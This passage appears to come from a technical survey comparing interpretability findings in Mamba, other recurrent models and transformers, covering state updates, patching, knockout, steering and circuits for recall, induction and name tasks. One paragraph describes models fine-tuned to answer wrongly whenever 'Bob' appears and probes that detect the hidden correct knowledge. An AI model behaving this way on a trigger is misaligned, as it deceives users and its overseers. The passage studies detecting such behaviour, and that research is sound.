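The model computes *a<sub>t</sub>*, *B<sub>t</sub>*, *x<sub>t</sub>* and *C<sub>t</sub>* afresh at each token. The head first multiplies its whole state by the decay *a<sub>t</sub>*, a number between 0 and 1, so everything in it fades at the same rate. It then stores the vector *x<sub>t</sub>* under the vector *B<sub>t</sub>* by adding the product of every component of one with every component of the other. Finally, it uses *C<sub>t</sub>* to read from the state, which gives the head's output:

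$$y_t = m_t^{\top} C_t$$

Dao and Gu usually give these vectors 64 or 128 components. If *B* has 128 and *x* has 64, the state contains 8,192 numbers, however long the text is. An attention head with 128-component keys and values stores 256 numbers per token, so its cache reaches that size after 32 tokens and keeps growing.

Writing out the first three updates shows what the state contains:

$$m_3 = a_3a_2\,B_1x_1^{\top} + a_3\,B_2x_2^{\top} + B_3x_3^{\top}$$

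Each earlier token's contribution is still there, multiplied by all the decays since. Reading the state at position *t* therefore gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_{ts}\,x_s, \qquad w_{ts} = \Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t} a_r\Big)\,(C_t\cdot B_s)$$

This has the same form as an attention head's output, a weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier positions.

| | Attention head | Mamba-2 head |
|---|---|---|
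| What the current position looks for | Query | *C<sub>t</sub>* |
| What an earlier position matches on | Key | *B<sub>s</sub>* |
| What the head copies | Value | *x<sub>s</sub>* |
| Effect of distance | Depends on how the model encodes word order | Product of the decays since position *s* |
| Normalisation of the weights | Softmax | None |

The weights for all pairs of positions form a hidden attention matrix. The model doesn't need to compute this matrix, but researchers can calculate it and compare it with a transformer's attention weights. They therefore use the term "mixing head" for any unit that moves information between positions, whether by attention or recurrence.

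Mamba-2 has no softmax, so its weights can be negative and need not sum to one. A Mamba-2 head can therefore output almost nothing when no key matches, whereas an attention head's weights must still sum to one and often fall on the first token.

In Mamba-2's standard design, all the heads in a layer share the same *B* and *C*, so every head scores the match between two positions the same way. The heads differ in what they copy, how strongly they write it and how quickly they forget it. In a transformer, by contrast, each head has its own queries, so two heads in the same layer can match positions by different features.

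Some recurrent layers update a vector component by component rather than working as a lookup. RecurrentGemma-9B, a hybrid model, has this kind of state, and Kale and colleagues point out that it contains no stored product of key and value for a query to address.

### When two stored items overlap

Suppose a head has stored two items under keys of length 1, and the dot product of the keys is 0.3. The decay at the second token is 0.9. The head reads its state straight after the second write, with a query equal to the first key. The first item has decayed once and matches the query perfectly, so its weight is 0.9 × 1. The second has not decayed and matches at 0.3:

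$$y = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2$$

The query was for the first item, but the head's output is a mixture of the two. An attention head can avoid most of this interference because softmax amplifies differences between scores. Scores of 10 and 3, which are in the same ratio as 1 and 0.3, give weights of 0.999 and 0.001.

After ten more tokens with a decay of 0.9 and keys unrelated to the query, the weights fall to about 0.31 and 0.10, so the reading is weaker but just as mixed. The head could avoid this interference if all its keys were at right angles to each other, but a key with 128 components allows at most 128 such directions. Exceeding this number causes what Yang and colleagues call memory collisions, which make exact retrieval harder.

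### Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-1 and the short convolution

Gated DeltaNet, the model that Yang and colleagues propose, reduces interference by erasing before it writes. In the same notation, its update is

$$m_t = a_t\,(I-\beta_t B_tB_t^{\top})\,m_{t-1} + \beta_t B_t x_t^{\top}$$

The term in brackets removes what the state already holds under the new key, and the writing strength *β<sub>t</sub>*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it is removed. Suppose a box is described first as red and later as blue, and the model uses the same key both times. Mamba-2 with a decay of 0.9 would retrieve 0.9 of "red" plus all of "blue", while Gated DeltaNet with a writing strength of 1 would retrieve only "blue".

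When keys overlap only partly, retrieval improves for the newer item. In the two-item example, a query equal to the second key returns exactly the second value, whereas Mamba-2 would add 0.27 of the first value. A query equal to the first key returns 0.82 of the first value but still adds 0.3 of the second.

Yang and colleagues tested these effects by hiding one item in a long text and asking the models to retrieve it. They compared three models, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on the same data. One of them, DeltaNet, is an older design that erases but has no decay.

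| Hidden item and surrounding text | DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass key in repetitive filler, 8K tokens | 98.8% | 30.4% | 91.8% |
| Number in real essays, 4K tokens | 18.6% | 56.2% | 92.2% |
| Long random identifier in real essays, 4K tokens | 22.4% | 4.6% | 27.6% |

Repetitive filler gives the model little else to store, so the main risk is that the number fades from memory, and DeltaNet does best. Essays fill the memory with other content, and a model that can't let that content fade has trouble retrieving the number. The 8K test is twice the length of the training texts, which could explain some of Mamba-2's failure, but Mamba-2's accuracy had already fallen to 65.4% at the training length of 4K.

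Mamba-1, the original Mamba, has no heads in the usual sense. It runs a separate recurrence for each channel (each component of the layer's internal vector). Every number in a channel's state can have its own decay, whereas a Mamba-2 head has one decay for its whole state. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) derives a hidden attention matrix for each channel. One small image model has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three heads. A researcher comparing Mamba-1 with a transformer head by head must therefore group the channels or treat the whole layer as one unit.

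All three recurrent models, Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, also contain a short convolution, which mixes each position with the few positions just before it. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes it as a local memory that feeds the state update. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, count it as one of the two ways a Mamba layer moves information between positions.

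The convolution matters for tasks such as completing "Nathan" after a second "N". A transformer needs a previous-token head and an induction head in a later layer to do this. Mamba-1 computes its keys from the convolution's output, so the key for "athan" can already include information about the "N" before it, and one layer can in principle perform both steps.

### Why a fixed-size state cannot copy any text

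Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a model with a fixed-size state can't copy arbitrarily long text. In their task, the model reads a string of *L* tokens, then a marker, and must repeat the string. After the marker, everything it outputs depends on the state it is in. Each state leads to one output, so the model can't copy more different strings than it has states. If it has |*S*| possible states and the vocabulary has *D* tokens, then

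$$\text{probability of error} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{|S|}{D^{L}}$$

For example, a 10-bit state has 1,024 possible values, but there are 17,576 three-letter strings, so the model can copy at most 5.8% of them, regardless of how many parameters it has or how much it computes at each step.

The proof assumes that the state has a finite number of possible values, that every string is equally likely and that only a perfect copy counts. Ordinary text is far more predictable than random strings, so a model can compress it, and most tasks need only part of the text. Jelassi and colleagues also note that real states are large. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

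A recurrent model may still fail well below this limit, because it has to learn to use the space. Jelassi and colleagues trained models from scratch to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. They also tested pretrained models with a phone book in the prompt. With 70 or more entries, a Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters outperformed a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though the Mamba models generally predicted text slightly better than Pythia models of similar size.

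When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words of the text to be copied, the transformers and Mamba models both copied less accurately, but Mamba's accuracy fell more. The largest Mamba model did not copy any shuffled 300-token string correctly. This fits the idea that Mamba relies on compression, though shuffled text is also unlike its training data.

The amount a model must remember matters more than the length of the text. In one lookup task, a model had to find a short sequence in a string and output what followed it. Recurrent models trained on up to 30 tokens did poorly on longer strings when the sequence to look for came after the string, but generalised perfectly when it came first, since they could ignore everything that didn't match. Gu and Dao also report that a two-layer Mamba, trained on sequences of 256 tokens, solved a simple induction task perfectly at over a million tokens.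 The task only required it to remember one relevant token.

### Patching a state and cutting its flow

Many experiments on transformers work unchanged on recurrent models. Recurrent layers also add their output to a residual stream, so an experimenter can patch the stream or a whole layer's output in the usual way. The effect of patching one Mamba-2 head is harder to isolate, because a normalisation step comes between the heads' outputs and the matrix that writes them to the residual stream. Changing one head can therefore rescale others in the same layer.

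Patching the recurrent state replaces what a layer has stored instead of what it outputs, so it has no exact counterpart in the experiments on attention heads. For the earlier prompt, "Red key: 7. Blue key: 4. The blue key is number", the experimenter runs the model on a version with the digits exchanged, saves a layer's state just before the last sentence, and inserts it at the same point in the original run. The model then processes the last sentence with that layer holding information from the exchanged version. If the answer moves from "4" towards "7", the layer's state carried information about which digit goes with which key.

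This patch affects every later token that reads the state, whereas patching the layer's output directly changes only one position. The convolution separately stores the last few tokens, so the experimenter must patch that memory too if the difference is that recent. Together, the two memories hold everything the model retains of the earlier text, so replacing both in every layer would necessarily match a run on the exchanged version and prove nothing. Patching only some layers, or only one of the two memories, is informative.

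Kale and colleagues use a careful version of this test in hybrid models. They replace the state at the final token with one from a separate prompt, then repeat this with a second prompt in which two people have swapped places, and compare the results. Both replacements disturb the model in much the same way, so the difference between the results should come from the swapped facts. The query that reads the state comes from the original prompt in both cases.

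Patching the convolution's output at one position tests whether information from the neighbouring tokens matters there. In Mamba-1, this patch changes the keys, queries and values together, so if it has an effect, the experimenter still has to patch each one separately to find out whether the convolution supplied the content or helped the model find it.

To block the flow between two positions, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, adapted attention knockout to Mamba. They set the entry for that pair in the hidden attention matrix to zero, which subtracts one term from the sum:

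$$y_t' = y_t - w_{ts}\,x_s$$

The other weights stay the same, unlike in a transformer. In the example with two stored items, cutting the first still leaves 0.3 of the second. In the attention head, blocking the first item would raise the second item's weight from 0.001 to 1. The same intervention can therefore have larger side effects in a transformer, so comparing effect sizes directly is risky.

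Endy and colleagues cut the connection between a single pair of tokens. They contrast this with the method of Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), who blocked a token from influencing all later tokens in Mamba-1. Blocking all later tokens at once shows whether any later position depends on the token's information, but not which one.

Information can still travel by other routes after a cut. In "Beats Music is owned by", the convolution can mix "Beats" into the vector at "Music" before the state update. Blocking "by" from reading "Beats" would then leave much of the information available at "Music". Endy and colleagues also cut all the channels in a layer at once, usually in nine consecutive layers, which is 37.5% of the layers in their smallest models. In a separate test, they divided channels by how quickly they forget and cut only the slowest or fastest third. Both tests identify a range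 of layers or a broad group of channels, not an individual head.

### Steering, lenses and probes

Paulo and colleagues asked whether three other methods developed for transformers also work on Mamba and RWKV, another family of recurrent models. The first was steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. To build each vector, they used pairs of multiple-choice answers in which one answer showed a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the other did not. The vector was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer.

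Steering had its largest effect in the middle layers of every model tested. In Mamba 2.8B, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same data. For several behaviours, it had little or no effect in either model. In a seven-billion-parameter RWKV model, the effects were generally smaller than in Llama 2 7B but more consistent.

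They also steered the recurrent state. They took the state after an instruction to write in French and subtracted the state after an instruction to write in English. Adding half of this difference once, just before RWKV began a story about dogs, made it write the story in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects, possibly because changing the residual stream also changes what later layers write to their states.

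The second method was the tuned lens, which modifies the logit lens by applying a trained linear map at each layer before the unembedding. In both Mamba and RWKV, its predictions were better than the logit lens's at every layer and improved steadily with depth, as in transformers. This isn't very surprising, because the method only needs layers that add to a residual stream, regardless of how they move information between positions.

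The third was probing for knowledge that a model doesn't express. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and the transformer BTLM-3B to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes to predict the right answers on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" instead, then tested them on hard questions that mentioned "Bob". *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (2025), a later version of the paper, reports an average AUC of 0.76 for Mamba and 0.69 for the transformer with one standard type of probe, where 0.5 is chance. Detecting that a model was in the "Bob" setting worked slightly better for the transformer, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.85 compared with 0.76 to 0.82 for Mamba.

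None of these experiments tests what an individual head does. Steering changes a whole residual stream or state, while the tuned lens and the probes read the residual stream without showing which component wrote the information there. The finding that steering works best in the middle layers doesn't show that Mamba gathers information there, because a vector added to those layers could work by changing what later layers do. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try circuit-based methods and recommend testing them on recurrent models.

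## Do recurrent models build circuits like those in transformers?

Experiments on particular behaviours give a more direct comparison than steering or probing. Researchers have traced how recurrent models make verbs agree with their subjects, recall facts, complete repeated text, choose between names and learn tasks from examples. These models have no attention heads to match with a transformer's by index, but the other three claims of sameness can still apply: same relative depth, same function, or same algorithm in different parts.

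### Grammatical number in an LSTM

To continue "The boy near the cars" with "greets", a model has to match the verb to the singular "boy" despite the nearer plural "cars". Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how an LSTM trained on Wikipedia does this. The network had two layers of 650 units, each with its own memory cell. The researchers set one unit at a time to zero and counted how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

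Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, were the only ones whose removal consistently brought accuracy down to around chance on the hard sentences. In the table, "little change" means a drop of less than 10%.

| Sentence | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets… | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| The boy near the cars greets… | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
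| The boys near the car greet… | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |

Unit 776 matters when the subject is plural and unit 988 when it is singular. General damage to the network would probably have affected both kinds of sentence, so this is good evidence that the two units carry grammatical number.

Their gates behave as such a memory requires. An LSTM updates each cell *C* with

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde C_t$$

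where *f* is the forget gate, *i* is the input gate and *C̃* is the new content. For unit 988, a singular subject closes the forget gate, which clears the cell, and opens the input gate, which stores the number. If the stored value is -1 and the gates then stay at *f* = 1 and *i* = 0, the cell still holds -1 after "near the cars". The real gates come close to this, although the input gate stays slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this could help with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

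The gates also need information about sentence structure. Another unit, 1150, tracks the main subject–verb dependency and has strong connections to the two number units. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes such syntax units as controlling when the number units store and release information.

The network doesn't need units 776 and 988 for short sentences because other units also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from these other units. It worked for a few words after the subject, but around the second noun it gave the opposite answer. The other units therefore seem to track the number of the most recent noun.

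The LSTM and a transformer perform the same function, getting the subject's number to the verb, but they use different algorithms. In the small transformers trained on agreement, the position that predicts the verb gets the number directly from the subject, whereas the LSTM has to retain it through every word in between. Lakretz and colleagues replicated their key findings with other random seeds and training settings, so the number units are not specific to one training run. We can't learn much about depth from this comparison because the LSTM has only two layers.

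### Recalling facts in Mamba

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) compared Mamba-2.8B, which has 64 layers, with Pythia-2.8B, a transformer with 32 layers. For 400 facts, they patched activations from a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" into the same prompt about Pelé and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" this restored.

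Patching the residual stream at the subject's last token had a strong effect up to about layer 46 and almost none above it. At the final position, the effect jumped to full recovery after layer 46. The information that determines the answer has therefore moved from the subject to the final position by about 72% of the way up the model. The same two sites appeared in Pythia, but were less sharply divided.

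In a second experiment, they stopped the subject's tokens from influencing later positions, in windows of ten layers, by replacing those tokens' input to the convolution and state update with an average from ordinary text. The answer's probability fell most when they blocked either the early layers, where the model has to combine the pieces of a name, or layers 43 to 48. The second range is just above the middle third of the model, which agrees with the patching results, and is close to the relative depth at which GPT-2 XL needs to read the subject.

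The preparation of the subject is harder to compare, because a Mamba layer has no separate MLP sublayer. Its output at position *i* is

$$o_i = W_o\,(s_i \odot g_i)$$

Here *s* comes from the convolution and state update, so it contains information from earlier positions. The gate *g* depends only on the current position. The circled dot means component-by-component multiplication. Patching *s* had strong effects only at the final position, much like patching attention outputs in GPT models. But no part of the Mamba layer matched Pythia's MLP sublayers, where patching had strong effects at the subject and not at the final position. Patching the gate had very weak effects, mostly at the subject.

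Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the output matrix *W<sub>o</sub>* has a critical role in recalling the fact, because patching the layer's whole output at the subject had a larger effect than patching *s* and patching *g* added together. However, multiplying *s* and *g* could produce this result by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *s* and *g* are 2 and 3 in the clean run and both 1 in the corrupted run. Restoring only *s* raises their product from 1 to 2, a gain of 1, and restoring only *g* raises it to 3, a gain of 2. Restoring both raises it to 6, a gain of 5, even though no other component has changed.

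They also edited facts with a method developed for transformers. It changes one weight matrix just enough that the vector for "Emmanuel Macron", for example, makes the model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". On 2,000 edits, the method worked in each of Mamba's three main projection matrices over a range of early to middle layers, and best in *W<sub>o</sub>*. Edits to *W<sub>o</sub>* and the gate's matrix became less successful after about layer 43, as we would expect if information about the subject has reached later positions by then. Earlier work on transformers found that the best layers to edit are not always the ones patching identifies, so successful edits don't prove that the edited matrix normally stores the fact.

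Another test replaced everything between the subject's vector and the answer with a linear map plus a constant. This formula recovered more than half the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. In both models, it did poorly on relations with many possible answers.

Endy and colleagues tested whether information passes directly from the subject to the final position. They used 672 facts that all the models in their main comparison completed correctly, and cut the connections from chosen tokens to the final position. Cutting the connections from the subject in the late-intermediate layers clearly lowered the answer's probability in Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2. Llama 3 and Mistral showed the same pattern. In the Mamba models, cutting only the slowest-decaying third of features had nearly the same effect as cutting all of them, while cutting the fastest-decaying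 third had little or no effect.

The results for other tokens differed:

- GPT-2 depended on the words of the relation, such as "is owned by", mainly in the very early layers. The Mamba models depended on them mainly in the later layers.
- Cutting the connection from the first token hurt GPT-2 and nearly all the Llama and Mistral models, but not Mamba, which has no softmax and so no need for an attention sink.
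- In Mamba-1, stopping the final position from reading its own entry in the last nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, even when it had been low. This remains unexplained.

Sen Sharma and colleagues found that blocking the relation's words from influencing any later token in Mamba's early-middle layers lowers the answer's probability by up to 50%. This does not necessarily contradict the first difference, because they blocked influence on all later tokens, not just the final one. Information may first move among the relation's words and reach the final position in later layers.

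The best-supported similarity is therefore the transfer of information from the subject to the final position, which has the same function and occurs at a similar relative depth in both architectures. The evidence for a shared algorithm is weaker because information about the relation seems to move through the two architectures differently. Mamba also lacks an MLP-like component at the subject, but this is weaker evidence of a difference because transformer families also differ from each other at this step.

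### Completing a repeated pair

Transformers complete a repeated pair of tokens, such as "N" + "athan", with a previous-token head and an induction head in a later layer. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used path patching to find out how the 24-layer Mamba-130M does the same with random tokens. Their sequences had the form A B … A, after which the model should predict B.

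They traced the information backwards in three steps, using 128 sequences for each condition and distances of 8 to 128 tokens between the two As:

1. They replaced the recurrent state just before the second A with the state from a sequence containing a different B. In layer 17, this lowered B's logit by 8 to 10. Layer 20 came next among the layers with a consistent effect, at 0.7 to 2.
2. They replaced the input to layer 17's state update at one position at a time. Changing it at B itself had almost no effect, but changing it at the token after B lowered the logit by 9 to 17.
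3. They replaced the inputs to the layer's convolution. Changing the input at either A or B greatly lowered the logit.

The convolution therefore brings A and B together at the token after B, where the layer stores them in its state. When A occurs again, the model can use it to look up B. Wang and colleagues call this one-token delay the off-by-one motif. In "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the model would store the pair "N" and "athan" at "and", the token after "athan".

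The delay isn't necessary, because the convolution at B can already read both tokens and the layer could store the pair immediately. Wang and colleagues don't know why the layer stores it later.

This is good evidence that the two models use different components to carry out the same algorithm. Both link a token to the one before it, store the link, and use it when the earlier token appears again. The third step supports this because changing the first A disrupts the prediction even though B is still in the text, so Mamba isn't just repeating any token it has seen. A transformer needs heads in two layers, while most of Mamba's computation for this task happens within layer 17. But Wang and colleagues compared the steps only qualitatively. They didn't run equivalent interventions in both models to measure how closely they agree.

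The depths don't match as well. Layer 17 is in the top third of Mamba-130M, while the induction heads in GPT-2 small's names circuit are about halfway up. But induction heads occur at various depths within a single transformer, so this difference is not strong evidence against a shared mechanism.

### Similar features in both architectures

Wang and colleagues also compared what Mamba-130M and the 12-layer Pythia-160M represent. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions are called features, and many are active only on a recognisable kind of text, such as the phrase "more or less". Each layer's autoencoder had 24,576 features.

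The researchers recorded when each feature was active on a million tokens of text. For each Pythia feature *i*, they then found the most similar Mamba feature in any layer:

$$\rho_i = \max_j\; \operatorname{corr}(v_i, v_j)$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* contains the Pythia feature's activation at every token, and *v<sub>j</sub>* contains a Mamba feature's activations at the same tokens. Choosing the best match from so many features inflates the score, so the average should be compared with baselines.

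| Source of the features compared with Pythia's | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia retrained with a different random seed | 0.725 |
| The same Pythia, with newly trained autoencoders | 0.806 |
| Random autoencoder | Below 0.2 |

Retraining Pythia lowered the average by 0.081, and changing the architecture lowered it by only another 0.044. The 2.8-billion-parameter models had higher averages in the same order, with 0.792 for Mamba, 0.847 for another Pythia and 0.878 for new autoencoders. Agreement with the recurrent model RWKV was lower, at 0.61 when matching from Pythia to RWKV and 0.49 in the other direction.

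A feature in a given layer of Pythia-160M usually had its best match at about twice that layer number in Mamba-130M. Mamba-130M has twice as many layers, so this supports the claim that matching parts of the two models sit at the same relative depth, but only for features, not for the units that move information.

The measure favours simple features. Correlations close to 1 mostly came from features that respond to a single token, which two models that read the same tokens could easily share. More complex features had lower correlations even when they seemed to concern the same theme, so a low score doesn't show that a feature is missing from the other model. Even a high score doesn't show that the two models use the feature in the same way.

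### Choosing between names

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a harder version of the task with Mary and John. One prompt introduces three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", which the model should complete with "Lucas". They used a Mamba-1 model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, which gets about 96% of such prompts right.

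They first patched each layer's input with activations from a prompt that had a different answer. The effects were largest at layers 0 and 39. They also identified these two layers by setting whole layers' outputs to zero.

A third experiment separated layers that move information between positions from layers that process each position on its own. They fed every layer's convolution with activations from the altered prompt, so that no layer could move information specific to the original prompt. Then they restored the normal inputs one layer at a time, each time choosing the layer that most improved accuracy, until the model reached about 90% accuracy. They always restored layer 39 first, and layer 15 was also in every final set. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, so it seems mainly to process each token on its own.

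Layer 39 also shows the off-by-one motif. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso separately patched the convolution's input from the current token and from each of the tokens before it. The important input came from the previous token, at the position just after each name. The convolution therefore moves each name one position forward before the layer stores it. Wang and colleagues found the same shift on this kind of task in Mamba-130M, so it occurs in at least two Mamba models and on at least two tasks.

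To test what layer 39 stores, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso took the input to its state update one position after a name and averaged it separately for each name. On a new prompt, they subtracted one name's average from this input and added another's. This made the model favour the intended new answer more than 95% of the time, which is strong evidence that the layer represents the names in a form that simple addition can change.

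An average from any of the first three names also worked at the other two of those positions. It worked much less well at the fourth and fifth names, which repeat earlier ones. The convolution in this model uses only the current token and the two before it, which isn't enough to distinguish a first mention from a repeat. An earlier layer must therefore have marked the repeated names. Layer 15 is an obvious candidate, since every minimal set included it, but nobody has traced what it contributes.

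Layer 39 has similarities to the name movers in GPT-2 small, the late heads that copy the other name to the final position after earlier heads detect the repeated one. It is about four-fifths of the way up, close to the name movers' relative depth, and it writes the information needed for the answer almost entirely at the final position. When the researchers removed its connections at all other positions from a reduced circuit, accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

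But the evidence doesn't yet establish that Mamba uses the same algorithm as GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads signal which name to avoid, and that signal depends more on the name's position than on the name itself. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found no equivalent signal in Mamba. The first three name positions are interchangeable in Mamba, which could mean that the circuit doesn't use their order, though other components might correct the order after the swap. They also leave open how the layers after layer 39 turn that layer's output into a name. So far, the similarity is in function and approximate depth, and it has been found for a whole layer, not individual heads.

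### Learning a task from examples

When a prompt gives examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, function vector heads bring information about the task to the final position. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) looked for equivalents in Mamba-1.4B, Mamba2-1.3B, two transformers and two hybrid models, all with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

They ranked each model's heads with Todd and colleagues' method. To test the ranking, they steered the model by adding the top heads' average outputs on prompts with correct examples to the same heads' outputs on prompts without examples. They steered between 2% and 20% of heads and compared the results with steering heads outside the top 20%.

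On tasks that rely on stored knowledge, such as naming a country's capital, steering the top heads by adding their average outputs clearly improved the transformers and Mamba but barely changed Mamba-2. Yet replacing the top heads' outputs with fixed averages hurt Mamba-2 about as much as it hurt the other models. Mamba-2's top heads therefore matter for the task, but steering them is not enough to make the model perform it. Wang and colleagues suggest that Mamba-2 learns from examples through a different mechanism, perhaps because each of its heads is too small to hold the task information.

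This comparison is difficult because the units differ in size. Mamba-1 has no separate heads, so the researchers counted each layer as one head. Steering one "head" in Mamba-1 therefore changes the layer's entire output, while in Mamba-2 it changes only a small part of it. Mamba-1.4B has 48 layers, and 2% of 48 is less than one, so the top 2% contained no heads. Using whole layers as units could also explain why Mamba was the only model whose top heads overlapped substantially between different kinds of task, since one layer can serve several functions.

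When Wang and colleagues steered one layer at a time, Mamba's middle layers had a large effect. This resembles the transformer results, where adding a function vector works best well before the last layers. The similarity is evidence that layers at a similar depth in Mamba-1 serve the same function, but only at the level of layers. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the same information passes from one step to the next, so the experiment can't establish that Mamba-1 and transformers use the same algorithm.

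Mamba-2 can learn from examples, so an inability to do so doesn't explain how it differs from Mamba. On tasks such as detecting hate speech, Mamba-2 gained little from correctly labelled examples. But when the researchers consistently replaced each label with another, so that prior knowledge no longer gave the right answer, every model, including Mamba-2, learned the new labels from the examples. Mamba-2 therefore shows the same behaviour, but there is no good evidence that function vector heads are responsible for it.

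Even in transformers, function vectors explained less on tasks that require understanding a passage. Steering had smaller and more variable effects on these tasks, and it made the transformer Qwen2.5-1.5B perform worse. So failing to find strong function vector heads on such a task would be weak evidence that a recurrent model works differently. The models were also trained on different data, which could affect where these heads form or how much the models rely on them.

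In both hybrids, the benefit of steering on knowledge tasks came mainly from attention heads. Zamba2-1.2B provides the clearer evidence because it has only 192 attention heads, compared with 2,368 Mamba-2 heads. In Hymba-1.5B, each layer has 25 attention heads and one Mamba head, so even a random selection of heads would be mostly attention heads. Steering both kinds of head in Hymba still worked better than steering attention heads alone, so its Mamba heads also contribute.

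## Do transformers and state-space models share a two-step retrieval mechanism?

Transformers and recurrent models match only loosely in how they recall facts, choose between names and learn tasks. Bick, Xing and Gu claim a closer match for in-context retrieval, finding an item in the prompt and using it. In their account, gather heads in both kinds of model summarize each part of the prompt in one token, and aggregate heads then read the relevant summary. They argue that state-space models are worse at retrieval mainly because a few of these heads work less well.

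The evidence for the two steps is strong in a cut-down version of Llama-3.1-8B but weaker in intact models. Only one of the pure state-space models in the study had not learned from a transformer. Small models with different architectures also seem to retrieve items differently when trained on a simpler task.

### A multiple-choice question in two steps

One MMLU question asks for the central node of 802.11 wireless operations. The options are on separate lines, "A. WPA", "B. Access Point", "C. WAP" and "D. Access Port", and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The model needs to know that the node is an access point, but it also has to find the letter that goes with that text. In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads do most of this second job:

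1. At the line break after each option, L16H22 attends to the tokens of that option and writes a summary of them there.
2. At the final position, L17H24 attends to the four line breaks, with much more weight on the second one, and its output raises the score for "B".

The pair resembles Chinchilla's content gatherers and correct-letter heads, although the content gatherers act at the final position and not at the line breaks.

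Bick and colleagues found these heads by removing layers from the top of the model, one at a time. They tracked the model's scores on MMLU and on six benchmarks that mainly test knowledge and score the full text of each answer instead of its letter. The knowledge scores fell steadily, while the MMLU score stayed about the same until they removed layer 17, when it collapsed. They therefore kept layers 0 to 17 and tested each layer of this smaller model separately. Layers 16 and 17 were both critical for MMLU but mattered little for the other benchmarks.

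Finally, they removed every head in layers 16 and 17 except L16H22 and L17H24. This pruned model still scored 66.3% on MMLU. Also removing L16H22 lowered the score to 24.4%, and removing L17H24 instead lowered it to 25.6%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. Neither head was useful on this test without the other, as we would expect if L17H24 reads the output of L16H22.

The knowledge scores stayed at 39% throughout, but this is weak evidence that the two heads contribute only to retrieval. Two of the six benchmarks offer two answers per question and the others usually offer four, so guessing would score about 33%, and the scores had little room to fall. Bick and colleagues also conclude that MMLU requires little knowledge. The lower 18 layers may also contain the knowledge but be unable to express it as full text without the layers above.

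### Why the intact model loses much less

The same two heads matter less in the intact model. Bick and colleagues gave it lists of key-value pairs, such as "scallops:84", and asked for the value of one key. With 20 pairs, accuracy was 85.6%. It fell to 76% without L16H22 and to 62% without L17H24. Removing L17H24 lowered accuracy more on longer lists.

The pruned model lacked 510 of Llama's 1,024 heads. It had no other head in layers 16 and 17 that could perform the same function, and no later layers to compensate. The intact model has both, including L17H27, which the researchers identify as another aggregate head. The tasks also differ, so comparing the two sets of numbers doesn't isolate the effect of pruning.

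A fairer comparison uses MMLU in the intact model. The researchers ranked heads by how much removing each one hurt performance on the key-value task, then removed them in groups. Removing 10 heads lowered MMLU from 68.1% to 61.9%, and removing 20 lowered it to 38.1%. Removing 20 heads lowered the knowledge scores only from 68.5% to 64.8%, although in this model they were high enough to fall much further. Retrieval in the intact model therefore depends heavily on about 2% of the heads, but not on a single pair.

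The effect of removing heads also depends on the question format. With 20 heads removed, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 84.3% to 49.3% on a conversational version of the science exam ARC-Challenge. On the version that scores the full text of each answer, it fell only from 54.9% to 47.3%.

These group removals don't show that every head in the group gathers or aggregates, because the researchers chose the heads only by their effect on accuracy. Their ranking of the 50 most important heads for 20 pairs also conflicts with the first key-value experiment. It includes neither L16H22 nor L17H24, although a drop to 62% would have put L17H24 in sixth place. Eight of the top nine heads are in layers 12 to 15, and removing L12H1 alone lowered accuracy to 42.1%.

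The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy. The two experiments probably used different settings, because removing the 50th-ranked head left accuracy at 90.5%, above the intact model's 85.6% in the first experiment. Small changes to the prompt can also affect the results greatly. When the prompt ended in "is" without a space, the model had to score odd strings such as "is84", and single heads had clear effects with only 20 to 30 pairs. Similar effects appeared only with much longer lists when the prompt ended in a space.

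### The same test in two state-space models

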